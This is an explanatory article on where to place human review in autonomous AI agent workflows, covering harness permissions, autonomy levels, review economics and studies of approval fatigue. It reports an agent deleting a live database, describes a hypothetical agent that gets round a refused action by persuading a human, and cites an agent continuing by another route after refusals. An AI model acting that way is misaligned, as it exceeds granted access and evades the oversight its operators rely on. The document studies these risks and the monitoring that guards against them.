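# Human checkpoints in autonomous AI workflows: why review is removed and where to put it back

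## What does an AI agent do between one human decision and the next?

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model pursues a task by choosing actions one at a time, basing each on the results of earlier ones. The model acts through tools, which might execute a command, edit a file, query a database or send an email. When a user asks about a failing program, a chatbot writes an answer and stops, while an agent opens the program's files, changes them and runs the program to see whether the change worked. The agent keeps going until the model produces a closing message instead of another action.

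A human checkpoint is a planned point in that sequence at which a person must decide something or inspect the work. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, describe it as a point where execution pauses until a person supplies permission, a clarification or some other input. People disagree about how many checkpoints an agent should have. Every pause takes somebody's time, and people who answer a long run of similar prompts tend to pay less attention to each one (approval fatigue). Without pauses, an early mistake can affect all the work that follows. Most of the evidence comes from agents that write software, in 2025 and 2026, and some of it may not apply to an agent that books travel or handles insurance claims.

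### The agent loop

These systems run on a cycle that engineers call the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final reply or a request for a tool call, which is a single action such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user with no tool call in it. Control returns to the user only at that point.

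One request can set off hundreds of tool calls, according to Bolin. Luo and Leon-Garcia cite a Codex run that lasted 25 hours.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a documentation page for the loop inside the company's coding agent Claude Code, walks through a much smaller case. A user asks for a fix to some failing tests. On the first pass the model calls for the test command and gets back three failures. On the second it reads two files. On the third it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which now pass, and the fourth pass is a one-line report to the user. Nobody had to decide anything between the request and the report. By default the software sets no limit on the number of passes or on spending. An operator can set either, and a limit of two passes would have stopped this run just before the edit. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same cycle in the company's own agent,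 Copilot. (The word "turn" is a trap for anyone comparing products: for Bolin a turn is everything between the user's message and the reply, while for Anthropic it is one pass round the loop.)

### The harness, where a pause can hold

The model in this cycle only produces text. Its request to delete a file is a few structured lines that have no effect until the harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries them out. The harness can also pause or refuse tool calls, so a checkpoint there can stop an action before it takes effect. According to Anthropic, the model determines which tools to call, and the operator controls whether the calls run. An operator can let a tool run freely, block it, or require approval each time. The operator can also add a hook, a small program that inspects a call before it runs and can alter or block it.

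A simpler method is to instruct the model to consult the user first. Codex does some of this through instructions in its prompt on when to consult the user before running a command. But such an instruction works only as long as the model follows it, whereas a pause in the harness takes effect whatever text the model produces. Luo and Leon-Garcia base their whole design on limits that, like this pause, do not depend on the agent restraining itself. The harness's limits may not cover every tool, however. Codex's sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections a command can reach, covers the command tool that comes with Codex, but Bolin points out that tools users plug in from outside have to enforce their own limits.

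Refusing a call blocks only that call, and the agent may still pursue the same goal another way. The harness sends the model a rejection message in place of a result, and the loop continues. The model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023, describes an extreme hypothetical case in which an agent that is not allowed to take an action sends an email that persuades a human to take it.

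Most production agent systems now have controls at this layer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 such systems as of April 2026. Of these, 15 had approval of individual actions, 16 had limits on scope (which folders or services the agent may touch), and 14 had written policies. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how engineers build agents, treats autonomy as a harness setting that an organisation can adjust for each task and tool.

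### One job, from the first file to the last email

Suppose a subscription company finds that some customers have paid twice for the same month. An employee asks an agent to fix the duplicate charges and gives it access to the code, the payment records, the payment provider and the mail system. The job might run like this.

| What the agent does | What a person could decide at that moment | Can anyone undo it? |
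|---|---|---|
| Reads the code and payment records | Which files and records the agent may see | Reading changes nothing, but nobody can call back data that has left the company |
| Writes a plan | Whether to accept, change or reject it | Yes, it is only text |
| Edits files in a separate copy of the code | Whether to allow each edit | Yes, from the version history |
| Runs the tests | Whether to allow the command | Yes, unless the tests reach the real payment provider |
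| Opens a pull request (a bundle of code changes that waits for review) | Whether the changes join the main code | Yes; once the new code is live, the team can restore the old code but not erase charges made in the meantime |
| Changes the live database | Whether to run this change on real records | Often, with a backup and quick action |
| Issues refunds | Who gets money, and how much | Not reliably: the company would have to get the money back from its customers |
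| Emails the customers | The wording and the list of recipients | No; a second email can only correct the first |

An action is reversible if someone can fully undo its effects without unacceptable loss or effort. Restoring last night's backup of the live database removes the agent's bad change, but also every genuine payment received since the backup. The same action is therefore easy to undo after a minute but harder after a day, and a person who checks the work later may have fewer options.

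An action's blast radius, meaning how much damage it could do if it is wrong, is separate from its reversibility. A mistaken email to one colleague can't be undone but hardly matters, while a wrong change to every customer's balance matters a great deal until someone notices, even if a fresh backup makes it reversible. Much of the blast radius depends on the access the agent has before it starts. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live (production) database. Wang and colleagues attribute the incident to settings that gave the agent write access to production systems during a development task. In the billing job, the employee likewise made a large decision before the first pass of the loop by giving the agent access to the payment provider as well as the code.

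Steps higher in the table can need a person too. Suppose the agent's plan counts any two charges of the same amount on the same day as duplicates, but some customers bought two subscriptions, one for themselves and one as a gift. The code, the database change, the refunds and the emails will all contain that mistake, and the tests may well pass, since the agent wrote them on the same assumption. A plan is easy to undo, yet reading it may be the easiest way to prevent a refund that is hard to recover. Shavit and colleagues warn that rare errors compound over long sequences of actions. If an agent gets each step right 99 times in 100, and the errors are independent, it completes a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37 times in 100.

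### Before, during or after

A person can approve an action before it happens, watch it happen with the power to interrupt, or review it afterwards. The practical difference is what happens when the person does nothing.

When an action requires prior approval, the agent waits until a person says yes. The refunds are an obvious candidate. Shavit and colleagues recommend prior approval for decisions too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error, such as an irreversible large financial transaction. They also note that approval is difficult because the person needs enough context to understand what the action will do, and has less time for each decision as the number of decisions grows.

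Under watch-and-interrupt, the agent keeps working unless a person stops it. An engineer might watch a database change go through in batches of a few hundred accounts and stop it if the totals look odd. This works only when the person can react faster than the agent acts. An agent could send a thousand refund requests before anyone has read the first line of the log. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that someone shuts down while it is arranging a five-person meeting, after it has sent two invitations. They suggest that agents prepare a fallback in advance, such as a script that tells the two invitees the meeting may not take place. The result is worse in billing, where a halt after 300 of 1,000 refunds leaves 700 customers still out of pocket, some of whom may have an email promising the money.

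Review afterwards lets the agent finish and relies on someone reading the record. It slows the work least, so it can cover many more actions. Shavit and colleagues say that actions reviewed only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. File edits easily meet this condition. A pull request combines review afterwards with approval, because the reviewer sees the edits after the agent has made them but before they join the main code. Placing checkpoints well is largely a matter of finding points like this, where the agent has already done a large amount of work but none of it has yet had an outside effect.

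Zhou and colleagues also list approval before and review after among the common patterns. Their remaining pattern is the escalation trigger, in which the agent runs on its own until a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then stops and waits for a person. This is better understood as a rule for when to require approval beforehand. The company might let refunds under $20 go through and stop the agent at anything larger.

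All of this can happen in a single job. The employee approves the plan, lets the agent edit and test freely, and has a colleague review the pull request. An engineer watches the database change. Refunds and emails go out only after a person approves them.

### Levels of automation, and of autonomy

Engineers faced the same question long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation for the remote control of undersea vehicles, running from full human control to a computer that decides everything itself. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined this by separating four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can sit at a different level for each. The billing agent might gather and analyse information on its own, choose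 an action with some human input, and issue refunds only after approval. They also observed that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. The employee who used to repair billing faults now judges the agent's repairs, and may not be good at this even if they were good at the old job.

The idea of levels spread, most visibly to the standard scale for driving automation. For agents, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that a scale can rest on how well the agent performs tasks, on the agent's role, or on the user's role. Checkpoints concern the user's role, and the fullest scale of that kind comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has since adopted it for sorting agents by risk. It has five levels:

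- **Operator:** the user directs the work and the agent helps when called on.
- **Collaborator:** the two plan and work together, and the user can take over at any time.
- **Consultant:** the agent leads, and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
- **Approver:** the agent comes back only when it is stuck or needs a signature on a consequential action.
- **Observer:** the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, nothing more.

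Feng and colleagues sketch how an agent would handle a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States at all five levels of autonomy, with the same model and tools. The differences can look small. When the user is a consultant, the agent asks what the report should look like, while an agent whose user is an approver picks a format and asks for confirmation. Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent may still have to consult its user before every action. This is plausible because changing a permission setting in the harness changes the agent's autonomy without changing the model.

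The scale fits a single step better than a whole job. In the billing example, the user is an observer while the tests run, a consultant on the plan and an approver for the refunds, so a single level for the agent would hide important differences between steps. A level also records a person's role but not how well they perform it. Feng and colleagues concede that if a simple approval is the only safeguard against a risky result, an approver-level agent has similar risks to one that needs no approval. Their definition of a "user" also includes other AI agents, so the approver may not be a person.

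## Why are agents built to run with less human review?

A user who doesn't have to approve each step can do something else while the agent works, and that free time is much of what the buyer pays for. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch post for a setting in which an automated reviewer takes over most permission prompts, says that if you have to approve every file edit and command, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an overnight run at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. An engineer started an agent at 10 p.m., and it ran until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests. If the agent had needed permission at 10:05, it would have been stuck until the engineer woke up.

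### What the prompts cost

An agent might need 40 minutes to do a job and have to ask for permission 60 times along the way. If the person takes two minutes to answer each request, because they are on the phone or reading email, the waits add two hours. The job then takes two hours and 40 minutes, and the agent is idle for three quarters of that time.

Running several jobs at once lets a person use the time spent waiting, but they still have to answer every prompt. If each prompt takes 20 seconds to read and answer, ten such jobs take 200 minutes of the person's day, in 600 interruptions. Each agent works for 40 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, so a person who did nothing else could keep at most three agents busy, and a fourth would only make the queue longer.

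In a study Anthropic made of its own workforce, agents spent a similar proportion of the elapsed time in Claude sessions, 80%, waiting for human input (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*). *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which reports that study, calls human attention the bottleneck for agent output. But permission prompts are probably not the main cause of the waiting, because Anthropic's staff already had auto mode as their default by August (Anthropic, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Much of the time, the agents were presumably waiting for a next instruction or for someone to look at a result.

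Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the workforce study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not matter much, because an idle agent costs very little, unlike an idle employee, and waiting for review is a problem only when somebody needs the result sooner. The shortage of human attention is harder to dismiss. Hochstein lists the study's estimates of how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. Since a week has only 168 hours, engineers at Anthropic can't check everything, whatever the company's review policy.

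### How much freedom users give

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is a large study of how people supervise agents in ordinary use. In Claude Code, the researchers could follow whole sessions, so they measured how long each turn lasted, from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. On Anthropic's public API, which other firms use to build their own agents on Claude, they could see only individual tool calls, and they took a random sample of 998,481. Privacy rules kept them from reading the underlying data, so they had Claude score each call for risk and autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10 and estimate whether a person was involved.

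The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the fall may be due to a large influx of new users and to people returning from holiday hobby projects to ordinary work.

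People also approved fewer actions by hand as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

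This reading is plausible, but the data support it less firmly than they seem to. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had run about five a day. Such people may have liked auto-approval from the start. The interruption rate is also a rate per turn, and experienced users' turns may contain more actions. A follow-up study from June, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found that one prompt from a novice set off about five actions and one from an expert about 12. If those numbers applied here, 5% and 9% of turns would come to about 1 interruption per hundred actions for new users and 0.75 for experienced ones, which is a slight fall. (The follow-up rated expertise at the task, not time spent with the tool, so this is only a rough check.)

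Claude Code stopped itself more often than people interrupted it, at least on complex tasks. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), then to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%) or ask for missing credentials (12%). Only 11% of its stops were to get approval. People mostly interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). These pauses mostly gave the agent something it lacked, and few look like a person clicking "yes" to a routine command.

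Anthropic judged that 80% of tool calls on its public API came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible. The share of jobs that include an irreversible action could be higher than 0.8%, because one job can involve many tool calls. For example, if every job consisted of 124 harmless edits and one email to a customer, only 0.8% of actions would be irreversible, but every job would include one.

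The study has other considerable limits, most of which it reports. It covers one provider, which sells the agent being studied. The session data come from one product that people use overwhelmingly for software. Sampling by tool call gives extra weight to long jobs with many small steps. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true share of supervised calls is probably lower than 73%. The data may also miss some human review, because customers may check an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Several of the riskiest groups of actions appear to have been security tests.

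### Could agents handle more?

Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang" from these data, meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. One argument is that the longest turns grew smoothly, whereas they should have jumped at each release if better models had been the only cause. Existing models could therefore presumably have run for longer all along. Another is that Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The study also cites METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could, with a 50% success rate, complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. By comparison, the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes.

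The comparison with METR is the weakest of these, and Anthropic itself warns that the two numbers measure different things. METR's five hours is the time a person would need for the work, and 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. If the agent did five hours of human work in those 42 minutes, there would be no overhang. METR's figure is also for tasks the agent completes only half the time, and few people would leave an agent alone with the billing system at that success rate.

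Another explanation for the staff figures is that people intervened less because the models got better, in which case users may have been giving the agent about as much freedom as it could handle at each point. The smooth growth is better evidence, though it could also have come from users gradually moving to newer models and larger tasks.

The June follow-up helps to show where spare capacity might be. It analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and used a classifier to attribute each meaningful decision to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run), so they had already handed over most of the execution.

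The person's knowledge of the task still mattered a good deal. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a classifier judged that it had met the user's goal and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions and people with at least intermediate knowledge in 28–33%, after adjustment for the kind and value of the work. The agent does its job more often than these rates indicate, since a good result can leave no hard evidence, and at least partial success was far more common (77% for novices and 91–92% for the rest). The gap between novices and everyone else suggests that there is more room to cut approvals of individual commands than to cut decisions that depend on knowing the subject.

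Vorwerck gives the nearest thing to an update of the February measurements. Across all Claude Code usage, the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. This figure can't be placed on the earlier curve, which tracks turn length, but it does confirm that the prompts, not the tasks, had been causing most of the interruptions. It doesn't measure whether the agent used the extra time well.

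### Does the extra running time produce more?

In its August announcement, Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests. An engineer who used to ship four a week would now ship five, a large gain from changing one setting.

But these users chose the setting. Somebody who turns on auto mode may already have been shipping more, or may work on code with good tests, where an unattended agent is safer and faster. A team may have switched just as it hired people or started a new project. Anthropic doesn't describe any adjustment for such differences. Wilmers and colleagues reduced the problem by following the same Anthropic employees over time, and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. That increase can't be explained by adopters simply being more productive people, but it could be partly due to better models,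 which arrived during the same months.

Random assignment deals with both, and Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) shows how much difference it can make. The company recruited social scientists who had not adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, access to Claude Code for two months. It surveyed them and a control group over six months, and also followed about 250 researchers who had adopted such agents on their own. These adopters produced more research than people who hadn't adopted. Compared with the control group, the researchers given access at random started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers.

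That trial tested access to an agent, not the removal of prompts, so its results can't be used to correct the 25% figure directly. Its two groups also differed little in their use of AI (35% of the control group used it for analysis, against 42% of those with free access), and six months is a short time to produce a paper. Still, the trial gives two reasons to discount the pull request figure. The gains seen among adopters can be much larger than the effect of adoption, and the amount of work started can rise while the amount finished does not. A pull request falls between started and finished work, since someone usually still has to review it. If the 25% is real and the number of reviewers stays the same, they have less time for each pull request.

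### When checking is the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model around that problem. They compare two costs for every task. The cost to automate it is the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, so doubling the computing power halves the cost. The cost to verify the result is

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback time ÷ expert's experience

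where feedback time is how long it takes for the truth about a result to come out. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds. A venture capital investment may take years to prove good or bad, and whoever approved it is answerable for it throughout. An experienced person can often foresee the outcome without waiting, which is why experience lowers the cost. Experienced people are also expensive, though, and if their pay rises faster than their speed, checking gets dearer.

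More computing power doesn't affect the second formula, so as computing power grows, agents can do more tasks that nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues call the difference between the two shares the measurability gap. In the billing job, a program that won't run is easy to catch, but a wrong rule about which charges are duplicates might go unnoticed until customers complain weeks later. The model also fits the order in which AI products caught on, since chat, images and short pieces of code came first, and people can judge all of these in seconds.

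The number of people who can check agents' work may also shrink. People learn to judge work by doing it, and companies are giving the junior work to agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that junior people fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires at Anthropic. Anthropic is one unusual company, and its hiring could have changed for other reasons, but the drop matches what Catalini and colleagues predict.

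The model's conclusion that human time limits verification follows partly from its definitions. Catalini and colleagues count any check that can run automatically, such as a software test, as execution, so "verification" covers only the checks that still need a person. How much checking that leaves matters in practice, but it can't be determined from the model. Better tests and clearer logs could reduce the amount. Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in tools that make an agent's behaviour easier for experts to follow.

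### When someone else bears the loss

Catalini and colleagues argue that a company will often skip review even when a mistake would cost more than the check, because the company keeps the savings while others bear part of the risk. Suppose that reviewing an action costs $5 of staff time, that one action in a thousand would otherwise cause $10,000 of damage, and that review would catch every such case. Review then prevents an average loss of $10 per action and is worth paying for. But if customers bear 80% of the damage, the company's own expected loss is only $2 per action. Skipping review therefore saves the company $3 per action, but leaves the company and its customers $5 worse off overall.

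A buyer's preference for less review is good evidence of how burdensome review is for the buyer, but not of its overall value. Legal liability, insurance and the fear of losing customers shift some of the loss from errors back onto the company, but how much will vary greatly between, say, an internal report and a payment system.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly against giving up control. They collected statements about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, news articles and research, and sorted the claimed benefits and risks under 14 values, including accuracy, efficiency, privacy and safety. They then asked how each changes as an agent gains autonomy. They concede that an accurate agent can help people get more done, and that more autonomy can increase that help. But an agent's errors can take a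 long time to sort out, and the risks to privacy, security and safety grow as people hand over more control. Some of these risks fall on people who never chose to use the agent. In one example, an agent with access to phone conversations and social media publishes intimate information without the consent of the others involved.

Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computer systems reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and it took people comparing different warning systems to establish that there was no attack. The case shows that a person with independent evidence can catch a system's error. It is less useful as a guide to approving dozens of file edits in an afternoon, when the person usually sees only the agent's own request.

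The scope of the argument depends on what "fully autonomous" means. Mitchell and colleagues define it as the ability to write and execute new code beyond predefined constraints, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. Every coding agent writes and runs new code, but one confined to a sandbox with no access to the live database still has predefined constraints, even if nobody approves its commands. The paper therefore supports limits that the agent cannot override, and a person's ability to refuse, more strongly than it supports any particular number of approval prompts. It compares kinds of benefit and harm but does not measure how often either occurs, so it cannot show at what point the harms of more autonomy outweigh the benefits.

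### Removing the wait and keeping the decision

A permission prompt takes the same amount of time whether or not the person's answer adds anything. Users approve 97% of the prompts in Claude Code, so removing a prompt usually shortens the job without changing what the agent does. The few prompts that a thoughtful person would reject are worth keeping, and they need not take much time.

Before auto mode existed, the Nuro engineer Kai Zhou built a prototype in which a small model checked each pending action. According to Vorwerck, the model approved the routine actions (about 90%) and sent anything sensitive to a person. At that rate, the 40-minute job would produce about six prompts instead of 60.

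| Arrangement | Time for one job | Human attention for ten jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Person answers all 60 prompts, 20 seconds each | 2 hours 40 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Person answers 6 prompts, 20 seconds each | 52 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Person answers 6 prompts, 100 seconds each | 1 hour | 100 minutes |
| Nobody answers anything | 40 minutes | None |

In the third arrangement, the reviewer spends five times as long on each decision, yet the whole set of jobs takes half as much attention as it did at first. Removing review entirely saves only another 20 minutes per job, so most of the time savings come from dropping routine prompts. This assumes that the small model picks the right six decisions, which is difficult.

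The customers in Vorwerck's article make a similar split by hand. Zhou uses auto mode for all his coding but reads the agent's reviews of colleagues' pull requests before they go out. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to checking each tool call when a session touches production systems. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they may not be typical. But even these enthusiastic users make the decision themselves when a mistake would reach someone else or be hard to undo. Anthropic also still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

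Keeping the decision with a person does not guarantee an independent judgment. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers had set Claude Code at random to favour one option or another. The analysts had the final say, and they went with the favoured option 86% of the time. Such choices often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake.

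## How well do people catch an agent's mistakes when asked to approve each step?

A permission prompt prevents harm only if the person answering it notices a harmful action and refuses it. The most direct evidence on how often that happens is an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. People in the experiment refused about one in seven clearly dangerous commands.

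### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

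The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Their miss rates, meaning the share of harmful actions each let through, were therefore about 86% and 11%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole picture:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
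| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both a person and the automated reviewer would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People caught 5% of the commands that the automated reviewer missed (6 of 116), compared with 15% of those it caught (137 of 937), perhaps because some commands look harmless to both. A person clicking through prompts therefore adds little protection beyond the automated reviewer, at least for commands like these. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but points out that the automated reviewer alone would still have let 11% through.

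People blocked about 17% of planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, not the same people over time. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized where in the session the command appeared. If it didn't, the late group may contain more people who click quickly.

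Fatigue during the session also explains only a small part of the result, because testers were already approving about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. They may have arrived with a habit of clicking yes, failed to recognise the danger, or not cared what happened in a test environment.

### What the experiment leaves open

Anthropic was right to keep the purpose from the testers. If it had told them to watch for dangerous commands, they would have been more alert than usual, and the result would have been a poor guide to ordinary work. The sample is also large enough that the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way.

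The low stakes are a bigger worry. Participants who approve a deletion in a study environment lose nothing, and may assume that the organisers wouldn't let them do real damage. Paid testers may also want to finish quickly. But people who know they are being evaluated might take more care than usual. Developers guarding their own production database would probably do better than 13.6%, but the experiment can't show how much better.

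Anthropic was also testing a product it sells. It doesn't list the commands it used, and both scores depend on which ones it chose. It doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, either. A reviewer that refuses everything blocks 100% of dangerous commands, so a full comparison needs the false-alarm rate too (the share of harmless actions that a reviewer blocks).

None of the groups of testers knew what to look for, which is the experiment's most important gap for deciding where to keep people. The experiment therefore can't distinguish people who didn't look from people who looked and saw nothing wrong. It is strong evidence that a stream of prompts does not amount to a safety check, but we can infer almost nothing from it about an engineer who knows the billing database, gets one request to change it, and takes ten minutes to decide.

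People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked about 60% of the actions that overreached and allowed 94% of those the task required.

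Unlike Anthropic's test, Yan's study described actions in plain language, included more than a third of prompts that participants should have refused, and took about 11 minutes. The overreach was also milder than a dangerous command, so the two percentages don't measure the same skill. Still, Yan's result suggests that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention. Participants were more careful about some actions than others. Of the 34, 30 approved an unrequested phone call to the airport, but only 7 approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

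### How users treat their own prompts

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, but that rate alone doesn't show that they are careless. If one command in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands.

Users' settings are more revealing. A user can write an allow rule, which lets every command matching a pattern run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some rules (5%) allow any shell command. Another 43% cover an interpreter such as Python, which comes to nearly the same thing, because the agent can write a Python program that does whatever a blocked command would have done. (Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether these two figures are shares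 of all users or of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.)

62% of users have at some point turned off approval prompts entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts off. Some of this is sensible, such as when the agent runs in a disposable copy of the project with no access to anything else. Anthropic's figures don't separate those cases from ones where a developer turned off prompts on a laptop that stores passwords.

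Many practitioners also say they don't read permission requests carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. One-third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool, and a third interviewee stopped reading requests altogether when a deadline was three hours away.

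These answers probably make respondents look better than they are, and Salerno and colleagues suspect this of the answers about becoming less careful. People's sense of control is also a poor guide to how well they catch mistakes. In Yan's study, participants reported high control under all three permission designs, including one in which they set rules in advance and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions referred back to them.

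Salerno and colleagues conclude that if users click yes because they are tired or late, software that learns their preferences from past approvals will learn to permit things they never considered. Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals.

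### Why reading each prompt seldom pays

Suppose one prompt in a thousand is for a harmful command and reading a prompt properly takes 20 seconds. Even with perfect judgment, a user who reads every prompt spends about five and a half hours for each harmful command found. That is well worth the time if the command would have wiped the customer records, but not if it would only have lost an hour's work. The user can't tell the two apart without reading, because both kinds of command appear in the same small box.

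Users also learn from experience to approve without reading, because doing so almost always turns out fine and they get little warning that the habit is risky. Better agents make careful review harder to sustain. If harmful prompts become ten times rarer, the reading time needed to find each one rises to about 55 hours.

Psychologists described the problem long before coding agents. Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who automate whatever they can leave the human operator with the tasks they couldn't automate, including monitoring the automatic system. Bainbridge also drew on vigilance experiments, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source of information where very little happens (quoted in *Ironies of automation*, a 2020 blog post named after the original paper).

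Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed later experiments and found that people become complacent about an automated task when other tasks compete for their attention. Most people who use agents are in this position. Unlike a dial on a control panel, a permission prompt stops the work until somebody answers, but that person can approve the command without reading it, and the log will show an approval either way.

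Of the respondents to Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests. But Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found little sign that people with more at stake are more careful overall. They surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported doing this more often than the others for six of the seven types.

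Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and click through more prompts. The survey can't establish cause, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought may be reasonable. Still, the results make it doubtful that warning people about the risks would be enough to change how they answer prompts.

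### Why people push back on plans

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Part of the gap exists because there are usually several reasonable ways to do a job, and people can reject a plan just to ask for a different one. The 39% therefore doesn't measure how many mistakes people caught, and Anthropic doesn't report how many bad plans they accepted.

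Reading a plan is still a much better use of time. If reading one takes two minutes and leads to a rejection 39% of the time, the user gets one chance to redirect the work for about every five minutes of reading. The plan also comes near the start, when the user is more likely to be thinking about the task and hasn't yet answered 50 prompts.

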